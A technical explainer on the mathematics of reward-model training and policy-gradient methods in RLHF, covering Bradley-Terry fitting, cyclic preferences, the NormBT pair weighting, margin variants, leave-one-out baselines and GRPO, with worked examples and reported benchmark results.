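### When no single reward fits the preferences

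The argument that μ does not affect the minimum fails when no r_φ can match every pair. This can happen because the network is too limited or because the preferences do not come from a single reward. The fitted scores are then a compromise, and μ determines which pairs they fit more closely.

Munos, Valko and colleagues (2024), in *Nash Learning from Human Feedback*, analysed this for pairs made of two independent draws from one policy π, with a free score for every response. Setting the population gradient to zero gives a condition for each response y:

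(average true win rate of y against π) = (average predicted win rate of y against π).

The fit thus gets each response's overall win rate right, although it may get individual pairs wrong.

The fit can be badly wrong when preferences are cyclic. Munos and colleagues give an example with three people, each of whom has a consistent ranking of responses A, B and C. From best to worst, the rankings are CAB, BCA and ABC. If we pick one of the three people at random, A beats B with probability 2/3, B beats C with probability 2/3, and C beats A with probability 2/3. No set of scores can reproduce these probabilities, because A would have to score above B, B above C, and C above A.

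We fit the scores under two pair distributions, one where π produces the three responses equally often and one where it produces A 80 per cent of the time and B and C 10 per cent each. Pairs of identical responses have no effect, since their gradients cancel. Solving the win-rate conditions with A's score set to zero gives the following.

| Share of A, B, C in the data | Score of A | Score of B | Score of C | Predicted chance that C beats B |
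|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1/3, 1/3, 1/3 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0.50 |
| 0.8, 0.1, 0.1 | 0 | −0.48 | 0.48 | 0.72 |

The labellers are the same in both rows, and they prefer C to B only a third of the time. In the second row, most comparisons involve A, so the scores of B and C depend mainly on how often each beats A. C usually beats A and B usually loses to A, so C scores well above B.

A policy trained on the second set of scores would shift towards C. If the developers then collected new pairs in which C made up 80 per cent of the responses, the new fit would score B highest, and a further round dominated by B would score A highest. The highest-scoring response would keep cycling as the policy shifted towards each one in turn.

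Munos and colleagues proved more generally that if the best Bradley-Terry fit under π gets some pair wrong, another policy with the same possible responses has a different best fit. Their proof takes such a pair, y and y′, and makes y′ more common. The average win rate of y then depends more on that pair, so the old scores no longer satisfy the condition. The proof shows only that some score gap involving y must change, although the theorem is worded as though the gap between y and y′ must.

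Their remedy is a preference model, a network that takes both responses and predicts which one wins. With unlimited data and a flexible enough network, its predictions do not depend on μ, but with real datasets they still can. The effect of μ on an ordinary reward model depends on how badly the Bradley-Terry model fits, and perfectly cyclic preferences are an extreme case of poor fit.

### Which pairs carry the most information

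Return to the case where the Bradley-Terry model holds. Some pairs still pin down φ better than others, and Feng and colleagues give a matrix that measures this for any μ. With w(x) = 1 it is

Σ = E[σ(Δr*)(1 − σ(Δr*)) · g gᵀ], where g = ∇_φ r*(a) − ∇_φ r*(b).

The gradients in g are those of r_φ at the parameters where r_φ equals r*. For a large number N of independent records, the errors in the fitted parameters are approximately normal with covariance Σ⁻¹/N, so a larger Σ means a more precise estimate.

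Two calculations give the same matrix. The first is the curvature of the expected loss at the true reward. Section 2's formula for a single pair's second derivative includes the error weight times ∇²_φ Δ. In the population version, σ(Δr*) − σ(Δr_φ) replaces the error weight. This difference is zero at the true reward, so only the outer product remains. The second calculation is the variance of a record's gradient. That gradient is −(Y − σ(Δr*))g, so its variance is the variance of the label times g gᵀ. More curvature makes the minimum easier to locate and more gradient noise makes it harder, and together these effects give Σ⁻¹.

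The factor σ(Δr*)(1 − σ(Δr*)) is the label variance. Like the curvature for a single pair, it is greatest when the rewards are equal and shrinks as the gap grows. With the same g, it would take about 14 pairs with a gap of 4 to match one pair with equal rewards. When the gap is large, the labels are nearly always the same, so they provide little information about whether the gap is 4 or 6. The other factor, g gᵀ, is large when the two responses would change the parameters in very different ways.

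Feng and colleagues advise looking for pairs that score well on both factors. The factors can conflict, because responses with similar rewards are often similar in other respects. With a single feature h and reward r = wh, the reward gap is proportional to the difference in h, so an exact tie has g = 0 and gives no information about w. The product of the two factors peaks at a gap of about 2.4, where labellers pick the better response 92 per cent of the time. With many features, two responses can differ greatly in ways that offset each other and produce a tie, and these ties are very informative.

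Lin and colleagues reached what looks like the opposite conclusion, that pairs with large and consistent gaps make better training data. They trained an initial reward model, used it to predict the gap for each pair and discarded the pairs with small gaps. They reported that this improved both reward models and policies in tests on three open models with 3 to 7 billion parameters, using a public dataset of helpfulness and harmlessness preferences. They also had GPT-4 judge 512 of the pairs twelve times each. It gave the same verdict all twelve times on more than half of the pairs in the fifth with the largest predicted gaps, but on fewer than 40 per cent in the fifth with the smallest.

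Their theoretical argument is weaker than their experiments. It shows that the one-label loss is closer to the expected loss on lopsided pairs, but a label that nearly everyone could predict also adds little information. One of their measures, calibrated accuracy, is the average of σ of the predicted gap, so a reward model can raise it by producing larger gaps alone. The improvement in the policies is harder to dismiss. It probably occurs because real labels on close pairs contain errors that the Bradley-Terry model leaves out, such as carelessness or a preference for longer answers. Feng and colleagues' result assumes that the model holds, that Σ is invertible and that the dataset is large relative to the number of parameters. A reward model with billions of parameters and tens of thousands of prompts is far from meeting the last condition.

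### Several comparisons from one prompt

The Σ⁻¹/N formula also assumes that the records are independent, but pairs taken from one ranking are not. When Ouyang and colleagues shuffled such pairs, each response could appear in K − 1 separate updates, or eight for a ranking of nine. By the second of these updates, φ had already adapted to part of the same ranking, just as it does on a second pass through the data. They attributed overfitting to this repetition, so they put all the pairs from a prompt into a single update.

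Grouping also saves computation. Nine responses form 36 pairs, and scoring each pair separately would mean 72 runs of the network where 9 are enough. The combined gradient is simple as well. Let W_i be the number of responses that the labeller ranked below response i, and let Ŵ_i be the number that the reward model expects i to beat, which is the sum of σ(r_φ(i) − r_φ(j)) over the other responses j. The average gradient over the K(K − 1)/2 pairs is

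−[2/(K(K − 1))] Σ_i (W_i − Ŵ_i) ∇_φ r_φ(i).

If four responses all have the same score, each has an expected 1.5 wins under the reward model. The actual wins are 3, 2, 1 and 0, so gradient descent raises the scores of the top two responses and lowers those of the bottom two, changing the top and bottom scores the most.

Dividing by the number of pairs gives every prompt the same weight. Lambert notes that otherwise prompts with more responses would dominate the loss. A ranking of nine responses has 36 pairs and a ranking of four has 6, so the ranking of nine would count six times as much.

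Grouping the pairs does not remove the correlation between them, which makes the gradient noisier. Suppose nine responses are equally good and the labeller ranks them at random. Any one response is equally likely to have each number of wins from 0 to 8, so the variance of its wins is 6.67. If a different labeller had judged each pair independently, the wins would be eight coin flips, with a variance of 2. The ranking's gradient therefore has 3.3 times the variance, and its 36 pairs give about the same precision as 11 independent pairs. For K responses, the factor is (K + 1)/3. Ranking still uses the labeller's time well, since 11 separate pairs could mean reading 22 responses. But treating all the pairs as independent overstates how precisely the data determine the rewards.

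The correlation doesn't necessarily bias the scores. The Plackett-Luce model extends Bradley-Terry to rankings by using a softmax to choose the best response, then another to choose the best of the rest, and so on. Under this model, the probability that i ranks above j is σ(r*(i) − r*(j)) regardless of the other responses. Each pair's average gradient is therefore zero at the true reward, so splitting rankings into pairs only makes the estimated scores less precise.

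Developers can avoid that drawback by maximising the probability of the whole ranking. Zhu and colleagues analyse both this method and the pairwise one, and Lambert reports that Starling, an early family of open models, used such a loss. If the Plackett-Luce model is correct, standard theory implies that the full-ranking estimate is at least as precise as the pairwise one in large samples. However, the full-ranking method requires a stronger assumption about how people rank. The two losses are identical when K = 2.

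## Why equally wrong pairs can get unequal updates

The error weight is only part of what determines how far a preference pair moves the parameters. With r_w and r_l for the scores of the preferred and rejected responses, the length of the pair's gradient is

‖∇_φ [−log σ(Δ)]‖ = (1 − σ(Δ)) · ‖∇_φ (r_w − r_l)‖.

The second factor measures how strongly the gap responds to a change in the parameters, and it is the same whichever response the labeller picked. Xie and colleagues argue that this factor distorts training, because a pair of responses that the network represents similarly gets a small update even when the network misranks them. Their algebra is correct for the last layer, but whether the effect does harm depends on the data.

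### An exact result for one layer and a bound for the rest

In the final layer, as in the earlier worked example, the gradient of the gap with respect to w is h_w − h_l. The length of that layer's gradient is therefore exactly

(1 − σ(Δ)) · D, where D = ‖h_w − h_l‖.

D, the representation distance, is the distance between the hidden states from which the network computes the two scores. Hong and colleagues published the same formula a year earlier.

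For the layers underneath, Xie and colleagues have only an upper bound. Let J_w and J_l be the matrices of derivatives of h_w and h_l with respect to those layers' parameters. The gap's gradient there is (J_w − J_l)ᵀw. If we assume that ‖J_w − J_l‖ ≤ L · D for some constant L, the gradient for the whole network satisfies

(1 − σ(Δ)) · D ≤ ‖∇_φ [−log σ(Δ)]‖ ≤ (1 − σ(Δ)) · D · √(1 + L²‖w‖²).

The lower limit comes from the final layer alone. The upper limit needs the assumption, which is strong because two different texts can produce nearly the same hidden state in different ways, and L would then have to be enormous. Xie and colleagues also treat the gradient of the gap as proportional to D. An upper bound cannot justify this, but their measurements give it better support. Across pairs, the correlation between the two quantities was 0.93 for gemma-2b-it, a 2-billion-parameter model. For Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct,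 it was 0.68 at the start of training and 0.93 a little later.

An example with two features shows the size of the effect. Let w = (1, 0), and take a close pair with h_w − h_l = (−0.5, 0) and a far pair with h_w − h_l = (−0.5, 4.975). Both have Δ = −0.5 and an error weight of 0.622. Their distances are 0.5 and 5, so their final-layer gradients have lengths 0.311 and 3.11. The gaps change even more unequally, because a step of size η on w changes the gap by η(1 − σ(Δ))D². With η = 0.1, the far pair's gap rises from −0.5 to 1.06, while the close pair's rises only to −0.48.

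Distance also caps the gap, since |Δ| can't exceed ‖w‖ · D. Hong and colleagues found that ‖w‖ hardly changes from its starting value of about 1. With ‖w‖ = 1, the close pair's error weight stays between 0.38 and 0.62 until the lower layers move its two hidden states farther apart. The far pair's error weight falls much sooner. At a gap of 4, its final-layer gradient is only 0.09, less than the close pair's. The imbalance can therefore reverse if training goes on long enough, though a single pass over the data may not leave much time for that.

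### Reasoning pairs on RewardBench

RewardBench is a public test set of prompts, each paired with a better and a worse response. The pairs fall into four categories: Chat, Chat-Hard, Safety and Reasoning. Xie and colleagues grouped pairs with nearly the same Δ and found that, within each group, pairs with larger representation distances still tended to have larger gradients. Reasoning pairs had the smallest distances and the smallest average gradients.

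Preference pairs differ in how much text their two responses share. One prompt asks for a Go function that returns a number's largest prime factor. The two responses differ by a single letter, because the correct one tests whether j is prime and the faulty one tests n. In a typical Safety pair, one response refuses a harmful request and the other complies, so the two texts have little in common.

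### NormBT

Their remedy, NormBT, multiplies each pair's loss by a weight that shrinks as the distance grows. The ideal weight would be 1/‖∇_φ(r_w − r_l)‖, which would leave a gradient of length 1 − σ(Δ) exactly. Computing it takes an extra backward pass for every pair, so they substitute D, which the forward pass has already produced. The loss for a pair becomes

−ω log σ(Δ), with ω = D̄ / (D + ε),

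where ε is a small constant that prevents division by zero and D̄ is a running mean of the distances. After each batch, D̄ becomes 0.9 times its old value plus 0.1 times the batch's mean distance. The running mean is there because the typical distance shifts a good deal during training, and dividing by D alone would change the size of all the updates along with it.

The software must treat ω as a constant when it differentiates, which is called a stop-gradient. Otherwise, the network could lower the loss without ranking anything better, by pushing hidden states apart to increase D and thereby reduce ω.

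If a batch contains equal numbers of the close pair and the far pair and D̄ has settled at 2.75, the weights are 5.5 and 0.55, and both final-layer gradients have length 1.71. The far pair's gap still moves ten times as much as the close pair's, and making the gaps move equally would require dividing by D². The average weight here is about 3, although Xie and colleagues describe the weights as staying near 1 on average. Their description holds only when distances vary little. When distances vary more, NormBT can act partly as a higher learning rate. Xie and colleagues searched over learning rates for the plain loss, so this effect is unlikely to explain the whole gain.

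NormBT's weight doesn't depend on the label, so it changes the average gradient in the same way as drawing close pairs more often would. The average gradient is therefore still zero when the reward model matches the true reward.

### Results

Xie and colleagues trained both base models on two datasets: 80,000 pairs sampled from Unified-Feedback, a large mixture of public preference data, and the Skywork set of about 80,000 curated pairs. Each run made one pass through the data in batches of 256 and updated all the parameters. The scores below are the percentages of RewardBench pairs that each trained model ranked correctly.

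| Base model | Training data | Reasoning, plain loss | Reasoning, NormBT | Average, plain loss | Average, NormBT |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| gemma-2b-it | Unified-Feedback | 75.41 | 80.71 | 72.25 | 73.57 |
| Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct | Unified-Feedback | 71.70 | 76.93 | 74.70 | 76.96 |
| gemma-2b-it | Skywork | 77.46 | 80.71 | 78.63 | 80.12 |
| Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct | Skywork | 67.05 | 74.60 | 80.31 | 81.48 |

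(The paper prints 75.24 for the plain loss in the second row, but the four category scores average 74.70.)

The Reasoning gain averages 5.3 points. Changes in the other categories are mixed, and in the last row Chat fell by 2.2 points and Safety by 1.1. Five repeats with different random seeds on 40,000 pairs gave a Reasoning gain of 5.2 points with a standard error of 2.1, so it is fairly certain that Reasoning improves, but not by how much.

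The ablations, all run with gemma-2b-it on Unified-Feedback, mostly support the specific design. Replacing D with cosine similarity cut the average from 73.57 to 71.88, and measuring distance between hidden states averaged over all tokens cut it to 69.68. Removing the running mean cut it to 67.78, but this also rescales every update, so the drop may have little to do with the relative sizes of the updates for different pairs. Gradient clipping, which limits the length of the whole batch's gradient, gave an average of 72.69. Normalising the hidden states before the final layer, or using Hong and colleagues' penalty on the sum of rewards, left the average at the plain loss's level.

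NormBT also raised the overall score on RM-Bench, a harder benchmark built around subtle errors and misleading style, from 57.87 to 58.98. Math rose by 1.8 points, but code stayed at 50 per cent, no better than guessing, even though the method's best examples are buggy programs. Xie and colleagues also had the reward models pick the best of up to about 400 sampled responses, and a larger reward model rated NormBT's picks higher. They did not train a policy with reinforcement learning. They used stochastic gradient descent with momentum, whereas many reward-model developers use AdamW. AdamW rescales each parameter's update but doesn't change the pairs' relative shares of a batch gradient, so the imbalance should persist, but the benefit of correcting it under AdamW is untested.

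### Changing the error weight instead

Older variants of the loss change the error weight but not the distance. In each case, the gradient is minus some factor times ∇_φ Δ. The table gives that factor for a margin m = 3 and a smoothing level α = 0.1.

| Loss | Factor | Δ = −2 | Δ = 0 | Δ = 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain | 1 − σ(Δ) | 0.881 | 0.500 | 0.018 |
| Margin inside, −log σ(Δ − m) | 1 − σ(Δ − m) | 0.993 | 0.953 | 0.269 |
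| Margin outside, −m log σ(Δ) | m(1 − σ(Δ)) | 2.642 | 1.500 | 0.054 |
| Label smoothing | (1 − α) − σ(Δ) | 0.781 | 0.400 | −0.082 |

A margin inside the sigmoid adds little for badly misranked pairs, whose weight is already near its maximum of 1. It mainly keeps updating pairs that the model already ranks correctly. *Llama 2* (2023), which introduced the margin, reports better accuracy on clearly separable pairs but also more extreme scores. *HelpSteer2-Preference* (2024) moved the margin outside, so that a strong preference counts as several copies of the same pair. Label smoothing reverses the update at large gaps, as the last column shows, although Xie and colleagues describe it as weakening every update.

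On Unified-Feedback, the inside margin (71.23 and 74.15) and label smoothing (69.95 and 74.39) scored below the plain loss with both base models, while the outside margin beat it by 0.3 points or less. On gemma-2b-it, adding NormBT improved all three variants, with the largest gain, 3.5 points, for label smoothing, but no combination beat NormBT alone.

Results from other teams are no more consistent. With a 70-billion-parameter model, *HelpSteer2-Preference* reports 92.7 on RewardBench for the outside margin and 91.5 for both the plain loss and the inside margin. In *Skywork-Reward*, Liu, Zeng and colleagues (2024) tried seven alternatives on a 27-billion-parameter model, and none beat the plain loss's 93.8. In *Beyond Binary Preferences*, Afsharrad, Zhou and colleagues (2026) compared the two margins with smoothing that depends on the labeller's rating, using three models and two datasets.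 The outside margin scored best on RewardBench in three of the six combinations, smoothing in two and the inside margin in one.

Afsharrad and colleagues propose learning the margins. Each rating corresponds to a band of gaps between two thresholds, lo and hi, which training adjusts along with the scores. Differentiating their likelihood gives the factor

σ(hi − Δ) + σ(lo − Δ) − 1,

which is zero when Δ sits midway between the thresholds, so a "slightly better" label can shrink a gap as well as widen it. For the strongest rating hi is infinite, and the factor reduces to that of an inside margin with m = lo. The version with symmetric thresholds had the best RewardBench average in three of the six settings.

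### When a small update is proper caution

It can be reasonable not to correct for the small updates that close pairs get. If two responses are nearly identical, the labeller may have had no real reason to prefer one. *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024) describes filtering out pairs with similar responses before training, and *Skywork-VL Reward* (2025) describes removing pairs with near-equal preferences because they are ambiguous. Some close pairs, such as paraphrases, should have no reward gap at all. *reWordBench* (2025) reports that training reward models to score paraphrases alike makes the models more robust. There is also a theoretical reason. If the Bradley-Terry model holds and the features are fixed, the plain loss already weights pairs to give the most precise estimate of w in large samples, and a close pair's gradient is small because the pair provides little information about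 w.

NormBT amplifies any noise in the close pairs. Suppose the label on the close pair in the example is a coin flip and the model scores both responses equally. The pair's gradient averages to zero under either loss, but each label still produces an update. NormBT makes that update 5.5 times as long, which gives it 30 times the variance.

However, distance is a poor guide to whether a label is doubtful. *HelpSteer2-Preference* observes that labelling errors cluster among slight preferences, but a pair can be close in distance without the preference being slight. The two Go functions, for example, are almost the same text, yet anyone who runs them can tell which one works. Xie and colleagues recognise that some close pairs are doubtfully labelled, but argue that most of theirs are hard but meaningful, partly because they removed pairs with identical ratings. They concede that noisier data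 may need careful handling.

Their Skywork data were also unusually clean in this respect. According to Liu and colleagues, nearly three-quarters of the pairs in the original set came from scoring five responses with another reward model and keeping the highest and the lowest. Such labels may be biased, but they are consistent. So the experiments support NormBT where labels are consistent or a program can check the answer. If close pairs depend on taste, it would be sensible to have a second person relabel a few hundred before giving such pairs more weight.

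Another approach is to measure which pairs help. Wang, Donoway and Murfet (2026), in *Patterning in Practice*, estimated how upweighting each Skywork pair would change a 9-billion-parameter reward model's losses on RM-Bench, then retrained the model with weights chosen to reduce its reliance on style. Accuracy rose by 14.2 points on the benchmark's hard split, where style points to the wrong answer, but fell by 14.0 points on the easy split. Performance on a safety category also worsened, a side effect they traced to a small class of pairs. The method can favour a useful close pair over a useless one, which is impossible using distance alone, but it requires a benchmark that defines "useful".

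### What to log during training

A single gradient norm for the batch hides these differences because it mixes the categories and opposing gradients cancel in the sum. Tagging each pair with its category (code, safety, chat and so on) is more informative, with four averages recorded per category: the gap Δ, the error weight 1 − σ(Δ), the distance D and the product (1 − σ(Δ)) · D. The product is the exact length of the final layer's gradient for a pair under the plain loss, and it needs no extra backward pass. Periodically running a separate backward pass on each of a few hundred fixed pairs is enough to show whether D is still a reasonable proxy for the whole network.

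The product of the error weight and D can be low for two opposite reasons, and the error weight shows which one applies. If the error weight is also low, the model has learned the category. If it stays near 0.5 while D is small, the model has barely begun to separate those responses, and the next step is to read some of the pairs and check their labels. An error weight that stays high although D is large suggests contradictory labels or a learning rate that is too low. A few very distant pairs can supply most of a category's gradient, so spreads matter as well as averages.

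## The policy gradient, written over pairs of responses

Once the reward model is trained, developers freeze φ and begin to adjust θ. For a single prompt, the quantity they want to raise is

E[r(y)] = Σ_y π_θ(y) r(y),

where r(y) is short for r_φ(x, y) and the sum runs over every possible response. With the reward model frozen, θ affects this average only through the probabilities of individual responses, as *Aligning Language Models Towards Counterfactual Invariance* (2026) points out.

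### The log-derivative identity

Differentiating the sum gives Σ_y r(y) ∇_θ π_θ(y). This is correct but unusable, because nobody can add up a term for every possible text, and the sum is not yet an average that sampling could estimate. The derivative of a logarithm fixes this. Since ∇ log π = ∇π / π, we can replace ∇π with π ∇ log π:

∇_θ E[r(y)] = Σ_y π_θ(y) r(y) ∇_θ log π_θ(y) = E[r(y) ∇_θ log π_θ(y)].

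This is the policy gradient. To estimate it, developers draw responses from the policy, multiply each response's reward by ∇_θ log π_θ(y), and average the results. The vector ∇_θ log π_θ(y), written s(y) below, is the direction that makes y more likely. Statisticians call it the score function, which is unrelated to the reward model's scores. Because log π_θ(y) is a sum over tokens, s(y) is the sum of the gradients for each token.

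The earlier prompt has two possible responses, with rewards 2.0 and 1.0. Suppose a policy with one parameter θ produces the better response with probability p = σ(θ). The score function is then 1 − p for the better response and −p for the worse one. At p = 0.5, drawing the better response gives a gradient estimate of 2 × 0.5 = 1, and drawing the worse one gives 1 × (−0.5) = −0.5. These average to 0.25, which matches the derivative of the expected reward 1 + p with respect to θ. But half of the single-sample updates make the worse response more likely, just because its reward is positive.

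### Baselines

The probabilities of all responses always add up to one, so their gradients add up to zero:

E[s(y)] = Σ_y ∇_θ π_θ(y) = ∇_θ 1 = 0.

We can therefore subtract a baseline v(x) from the reward, as long as it does not depend on the response, and E[(r(y) − v(x)) s(y)] will still equal E[r(y) s(y)]. In the example, a baseline of 1.5 makes both estimates 0.25 and so removes the noise completely, which happens only in very simple cases.

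The additive constant that preference data cannot determine also drops out of the mean, but it can add a lot of variance to the individual estimates. With rewards of 102 and 101 and no baseline, the two estimates are 51 and −50.5. They still average 0.25, but it would take an enormous number of samples to estimate that average accurately.

The algorithms differ mainly in where the baseline comes from. Proximal policy optimisation (PPO), the standard choice in early RLHF, trains another network to predict the expected reward. Wu, Zhu and colleagues (2023) object in *Pairwise Proximal Policy Optimization* that two reward models with identical preferences can give different results under PPO, because the extra network has to learn each prompt's arbitrary constant as well as the useful differences in reward. The problem comes from errors in the learned baseline and does not affect the exact gradient.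 Comparing responses to the same prompt avoids it.

### Adding the KL penalty

With the penalty included, the objective for one prompt is

J(θ) = Σ_y π_θ(y) [r(y) − β log(π_θ(y)/π_ref(y))].

Now θ appears inside the bracket too, so the product rule adds a term, −β Σ_y π_θ(y) ∇_θ log π_θ(y). That is −β times the average score function, which is zero. What remains is the same policy gradient with an adjusted reward:

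∇_θ J = E[r̃(y) s(y)], where r̃(y) = r(y) − β log(π_θ(y)/π_ref(y)).

Software must treat r̃(y) as a constant when it differentiates r̃(y) log π_θ(y). If gradients flow through r̃, each response contributes an extra term, −β log π_θ(y) s(y), which does not average to zero.

At the start of training, the policy equals the reference policy, so the log ratio is zero and the penalty has no effect on the first step. The penalty grows as the policy moves away from the reference. The gradient reaches zero when r̃ is the same for every response, because a constant times the score function averages to zero. In the example, with a reference policy that produces each response half the time, this happens at p = σ(1/β). With β = 2, the policy settles at p = 0.62, and doubling both rewards raises this to σ(1) = 0.73.

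### Two independent responses

Now draw two responses, a and b, independently from the current policy, and consider

½ E[(r(a) − r(b))(s(a) − s(b))].

Multiplying out the brackets gives four terms. The averages of r(a)s(a) and r(b)s(b) are both E[r(y)s(y)]. In the cross terms, independence lets us split the average, so E[r(a)s(b)] = E[r(a)] E[s(b)] = 0, and likewise for r(b)s(a). Half of two equal terms is one of them:

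∇_θ E[r(y)] = ½ E[(r(a) − r(b))(∇_θ log π_θ(a) − ∇_θ log π_θ(b))].

Replacing r with r̃ gives ∇_θ J. In the example with p = 0.5, half of the pairs contain both responses, and each of these pairs contributes ½ × 1 × 1 = 0.5. Pairs of identical responses contribute nothing, so the average is again 0.25.

Wu, Zhu and colleagues derived this form for RLHF by taking the expected reward as the baseline, writing it as an average over another response, and averaging over the two orders of the pair. They note that Xu and colleagues had outlined a similar pairwise gradient in 2020. The identity also follows from an old fact about covariance, that it equals half the average product of the two variables' differences between independent draws. This applies because the score function has mean zero, which makes E[r(y)s(y)] the covariance between the reward and the score function.

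A widely used estimator computes exactly this. REINFORCE Leave-One-Out (RLOO), which Lambert describes, draws several responses to a prompt and uses the average reward of the others as each response's baseline. With two responses, the baseline for a is r(b) and the baseline for b is r(a), so the estimate is

½ [(r(a) − r(b)) s(a) + (r(b) − r(a)) s(b)] = ½ (r(a) − r(b))(s(a) − s(b)).

The two expressions agree for every pair drawn, and not only on average.

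The identity requires independent draws from the current policy. The routing solver in *Reward-Weighted Preference Optimization for Selective Combinatorial Optimization Problems*, for instance, starts its solutions from different first moves that the policy ranks highly. This gives useful variety, but the average over such pairs is no longer the policy gradient. If the responses are independent but come from an earlier policy π_old, each pair needs the factor

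[π_θ(a)/π_old(a)] × [π_θ(b)/π_old(b)].

For long responses these ratios can be far from one, so Wu, Zhu and colleagues clip the update as PPO does, stopping the gradient once the policy has moved far enough. Clipping makes training more stable, but the gradient is no longer exact.

### Groups of responses and GRPO

With G responses, the difference between a response's reward and the average of the others is the average of G − 1 pairwise gaps. Collecting the terms by pair gives

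(1/G) Σ_i (r_i − r̄_(−i)) s_i = average over all pairs of ½ (r_i − r_j)(s_i − s_j),

where r̄_(−i) is the average reward of the responses other than i. Nomand, Voss and colleagues (2026), in *PAIR*, prove this for any G. They also warn that developers who save computation by finishing only some of the responses must weight each pair by the inverse of its chance of being complete, or the estimate becomes biased.

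An average of this kind over all pairs is a U-statistic, a type of estimator that statisticians have studied since the 1940s. *Demystifying Group Relative Policy Optimization* (Zhou, Ye and colleagues, 2026) uses the theory of U-statistics to split the estimator's error into two parts. For the leave-one-out estimator, the main part is the error of an ideal estimator that uses the true expected reward as its baseline, and it shrinks like 1/√G. The other part comes from estimating the baseline and shrinks like 1/G. When the group is large, leaving out a separate network to predict the reward therefore adds almost no error.

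Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), which DeepSeek introduced in 2024 and used to train its R1 reasoning model, instead subtracts the mean reward of the whole group and divides by the group's standard deviation. Including a response's own reward in the mean only multiplies the estimate by (G − 1)/G, which a change in the learning rate can offset. The division has a larger effect, which is easiest to see when a program marks each answer correct (1) or incorrect (0).

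Suppose that k of the G answers are correct. The mean reward is k/G and the standard deviation is √(k(G − k))/G. Each correct answer then has a normalised reward, or advantage, of √((G − k)/k), and each incorrect one has −√(k/(G − k)). Let s̄₊ and s̄₋ be the average score functions of the correct and incorrect answers. Adding up the terms and dividing by G gives the whole update:

GRPO step = [√(k(G − k))/G] · (s̄₊ − s̄₋).

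Bay and Yearick (2026), in *GRPO, Dr. GRPO, and DAPO Are Three Operations on One Number*, prove this for a group of any size and a policy of any dimension. It describes the first update after sampling, with no clipping and no KL penalty. The multiplier is the group's standard deviation, and without the division it would be the square of that. For a group of eight:

| Correct answers | Correct–incorrect pairs | Multiplier without the division | Multiplier in GRPO |
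|---|---|---|---|
| 0 or 8 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 1 or 7 | 7 | 0.109 | 0.331 |
| 2 or 6 | 12 | 0.188 | 0.433 |
| 3 or 5 | 15 | 0.234 | 0.484 |
| 4 | 16 | 0.250 | 0.500 |

The division triples the update for a group with one correct answer and doubles it for an even split, so prompts that the policy nearly always or nearly never solves gain weight. Bay and Yearick, crediting earlier work, explain that in large groups GRPO maximises 2 arcsin √p instead of the success probability p. The slope of that function is 4.6 at p = 0.05 and 2 at p = 0.5. A GRPO step is therefore not, in general, an unbiased estimate of the policy gradient.

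Li, Lan and Qi (2026), in *When Right Meets Wrong*, write the same objective as a sum over all correct–incorrect pairs, each with weight 1/(G√(k(G − k))). They add that this weight can be omitted because every pair shares it, but pairs share it only within a group. With eight answers, the weight is 0.047 when one is correct and 0.031 when four are, so dropping it would change how much each prompt counts. They propose showing the model the incorrect answers while it trains on the correct ones, and the reverse. This raised accuracy by 0.3 to 1.9 percentage points on competition mathematics with two small models, Qwen3-4B and Phi-4-mini.

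### Are two responses enough?

If the update is a contrast between good and bad responses, a group of two should work. Wu, Ma and colleagues (2025) tested this in *It Takes Two: Your GRPO Is Secretly DPO*, and they argue that GRPO succeeds because of the contrast, not because of an accurate baseline. DPO is Direct Preference Optimization, Rafailov and colleagues' method of training a policy as its own reward model.

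With two answers and 0-or-1 rewards, a mixed pair gets advantages of +1 and −1, and the step is ½(s₊ − s₋). This is the two-sample identity with a reward gap of 1, so GRPO gives an unbiased estimate of the ordinary policy gradient with groups of two, but not with larger groups. Wu, Ma and colleagues reach the same conclusion by computing the average advantage of an answer with reward r, which is r − p in groups of two and (r − p)/√(p(1 − p)) in very large groups.

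The main experiments trained three models of 1.5 to 7 billion parameters on mathematics problems with checkable answers. Each run made ten passes through about 7,500 prompts, sampling a group of either 2 or 16 responses per prompt. Both settings had 512 responses per batch, so a batch covered 256 prompts with groups of two and 32 with groups of 16. The learning rate was eight times higher for the groups of two. On five benchmarks, the models trained with groups of two reached 98.1 per cent of the average performance of those trained with groups of 16, using 12.5 per cent of the responses and 21 per cent of the training time.

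The saving is large, but the 98.1 per cent figure slightly overstates the smaller groups' results because it includes accuracy the models had before training. Measured by improvement in mean accuracy over the starting models, the figure is about 94 per cent. Groups of 16 also had higher mean accuracy in 19 of the 25 comparisons, including all 15 with the 1.5-billion-parameter models. In a longer run on one dataset, groups of two overtook groups of 16 in less time when the software replaced pairs with equal rewards.

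Hard prompts may be a problem for pairs, since a pair with two wrong answers contributes nothing. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) advises using groups of two mainly when the policy succeeds 30 to 70 per cent of the time. At a success rate of 5 per cent, 90 per cent of pairs contribute nothing, compared with 44 per cent of groups of 16. But 16 responses make eight separate pairs, and the chance that at least one pair contains both a right and a wrong answer is 55 per cent, against 56 per cent for the single group. Wu, Ma and colleagues make a similar argument about equal budgets, but in their main experiment the runs with groups of two used 150,000 responses in total and those with groups of 16 used 1.2 million. Some prompts contribute nothing even in large groups. Bay and Yearick examined 215,608 mathematics problems that Llama-3.1-8B had attempted 64 times each, and 11 per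 cent had either no correct attempts or no incorrect ones.

*Agentic Multi-Turn Reasoning* (2026) proves that, with binary rewards and no clipping, GRPO and DPO both combine differences s₊ − s₋ with positive weights. The two methods are therefore related, but sums of the same vectors with different positive weights can point in different directions. GRPO also draws its pairs from the policy during training, while DPO usually uses a fixed dataset.

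The experiments also don't show what happens with a trained reward model, whose scores are not limited to 0 and 1. The standard deviation of two scores is half the gap between them, so dividing by it always gives advantages of +1 and −1. A pair with a gap of 0.01 then moves the policy as strongly as a pair with a gap of 4. Developers who want the size of the gap to count can leave out the division, which brings them back to the leave-one-out estimator.

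### The reward model's scores as fixed weights

In code, the developer computes an advantage A_i for each response from the reward model's scores and minimises

−(1/G) Σ_i A_i log π_θ(y_i),

with the advantages held constant. Differentiating this expression gives minus the estimated policy gradient. No gradient flows into φ, and the calculation never uses ∇_φ r_φ. The reward model could be replaced by a program or a person who returned the same numbers, and the update to θ would be identical.

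Developers measure progress by the average reward and the KL divergence, because the value of this expression depends on advantages that are relative to each new group. To test the gradient, one can use a toy policy with a handful of possible responses, compute Σ_y π_θ(y) r(y) exactly, differentiate it numerically and compare the result with the average of many sampled estimates. This test can reveal an error in the advantages that a finite-difference check with the sampled responses held fixed would miss.

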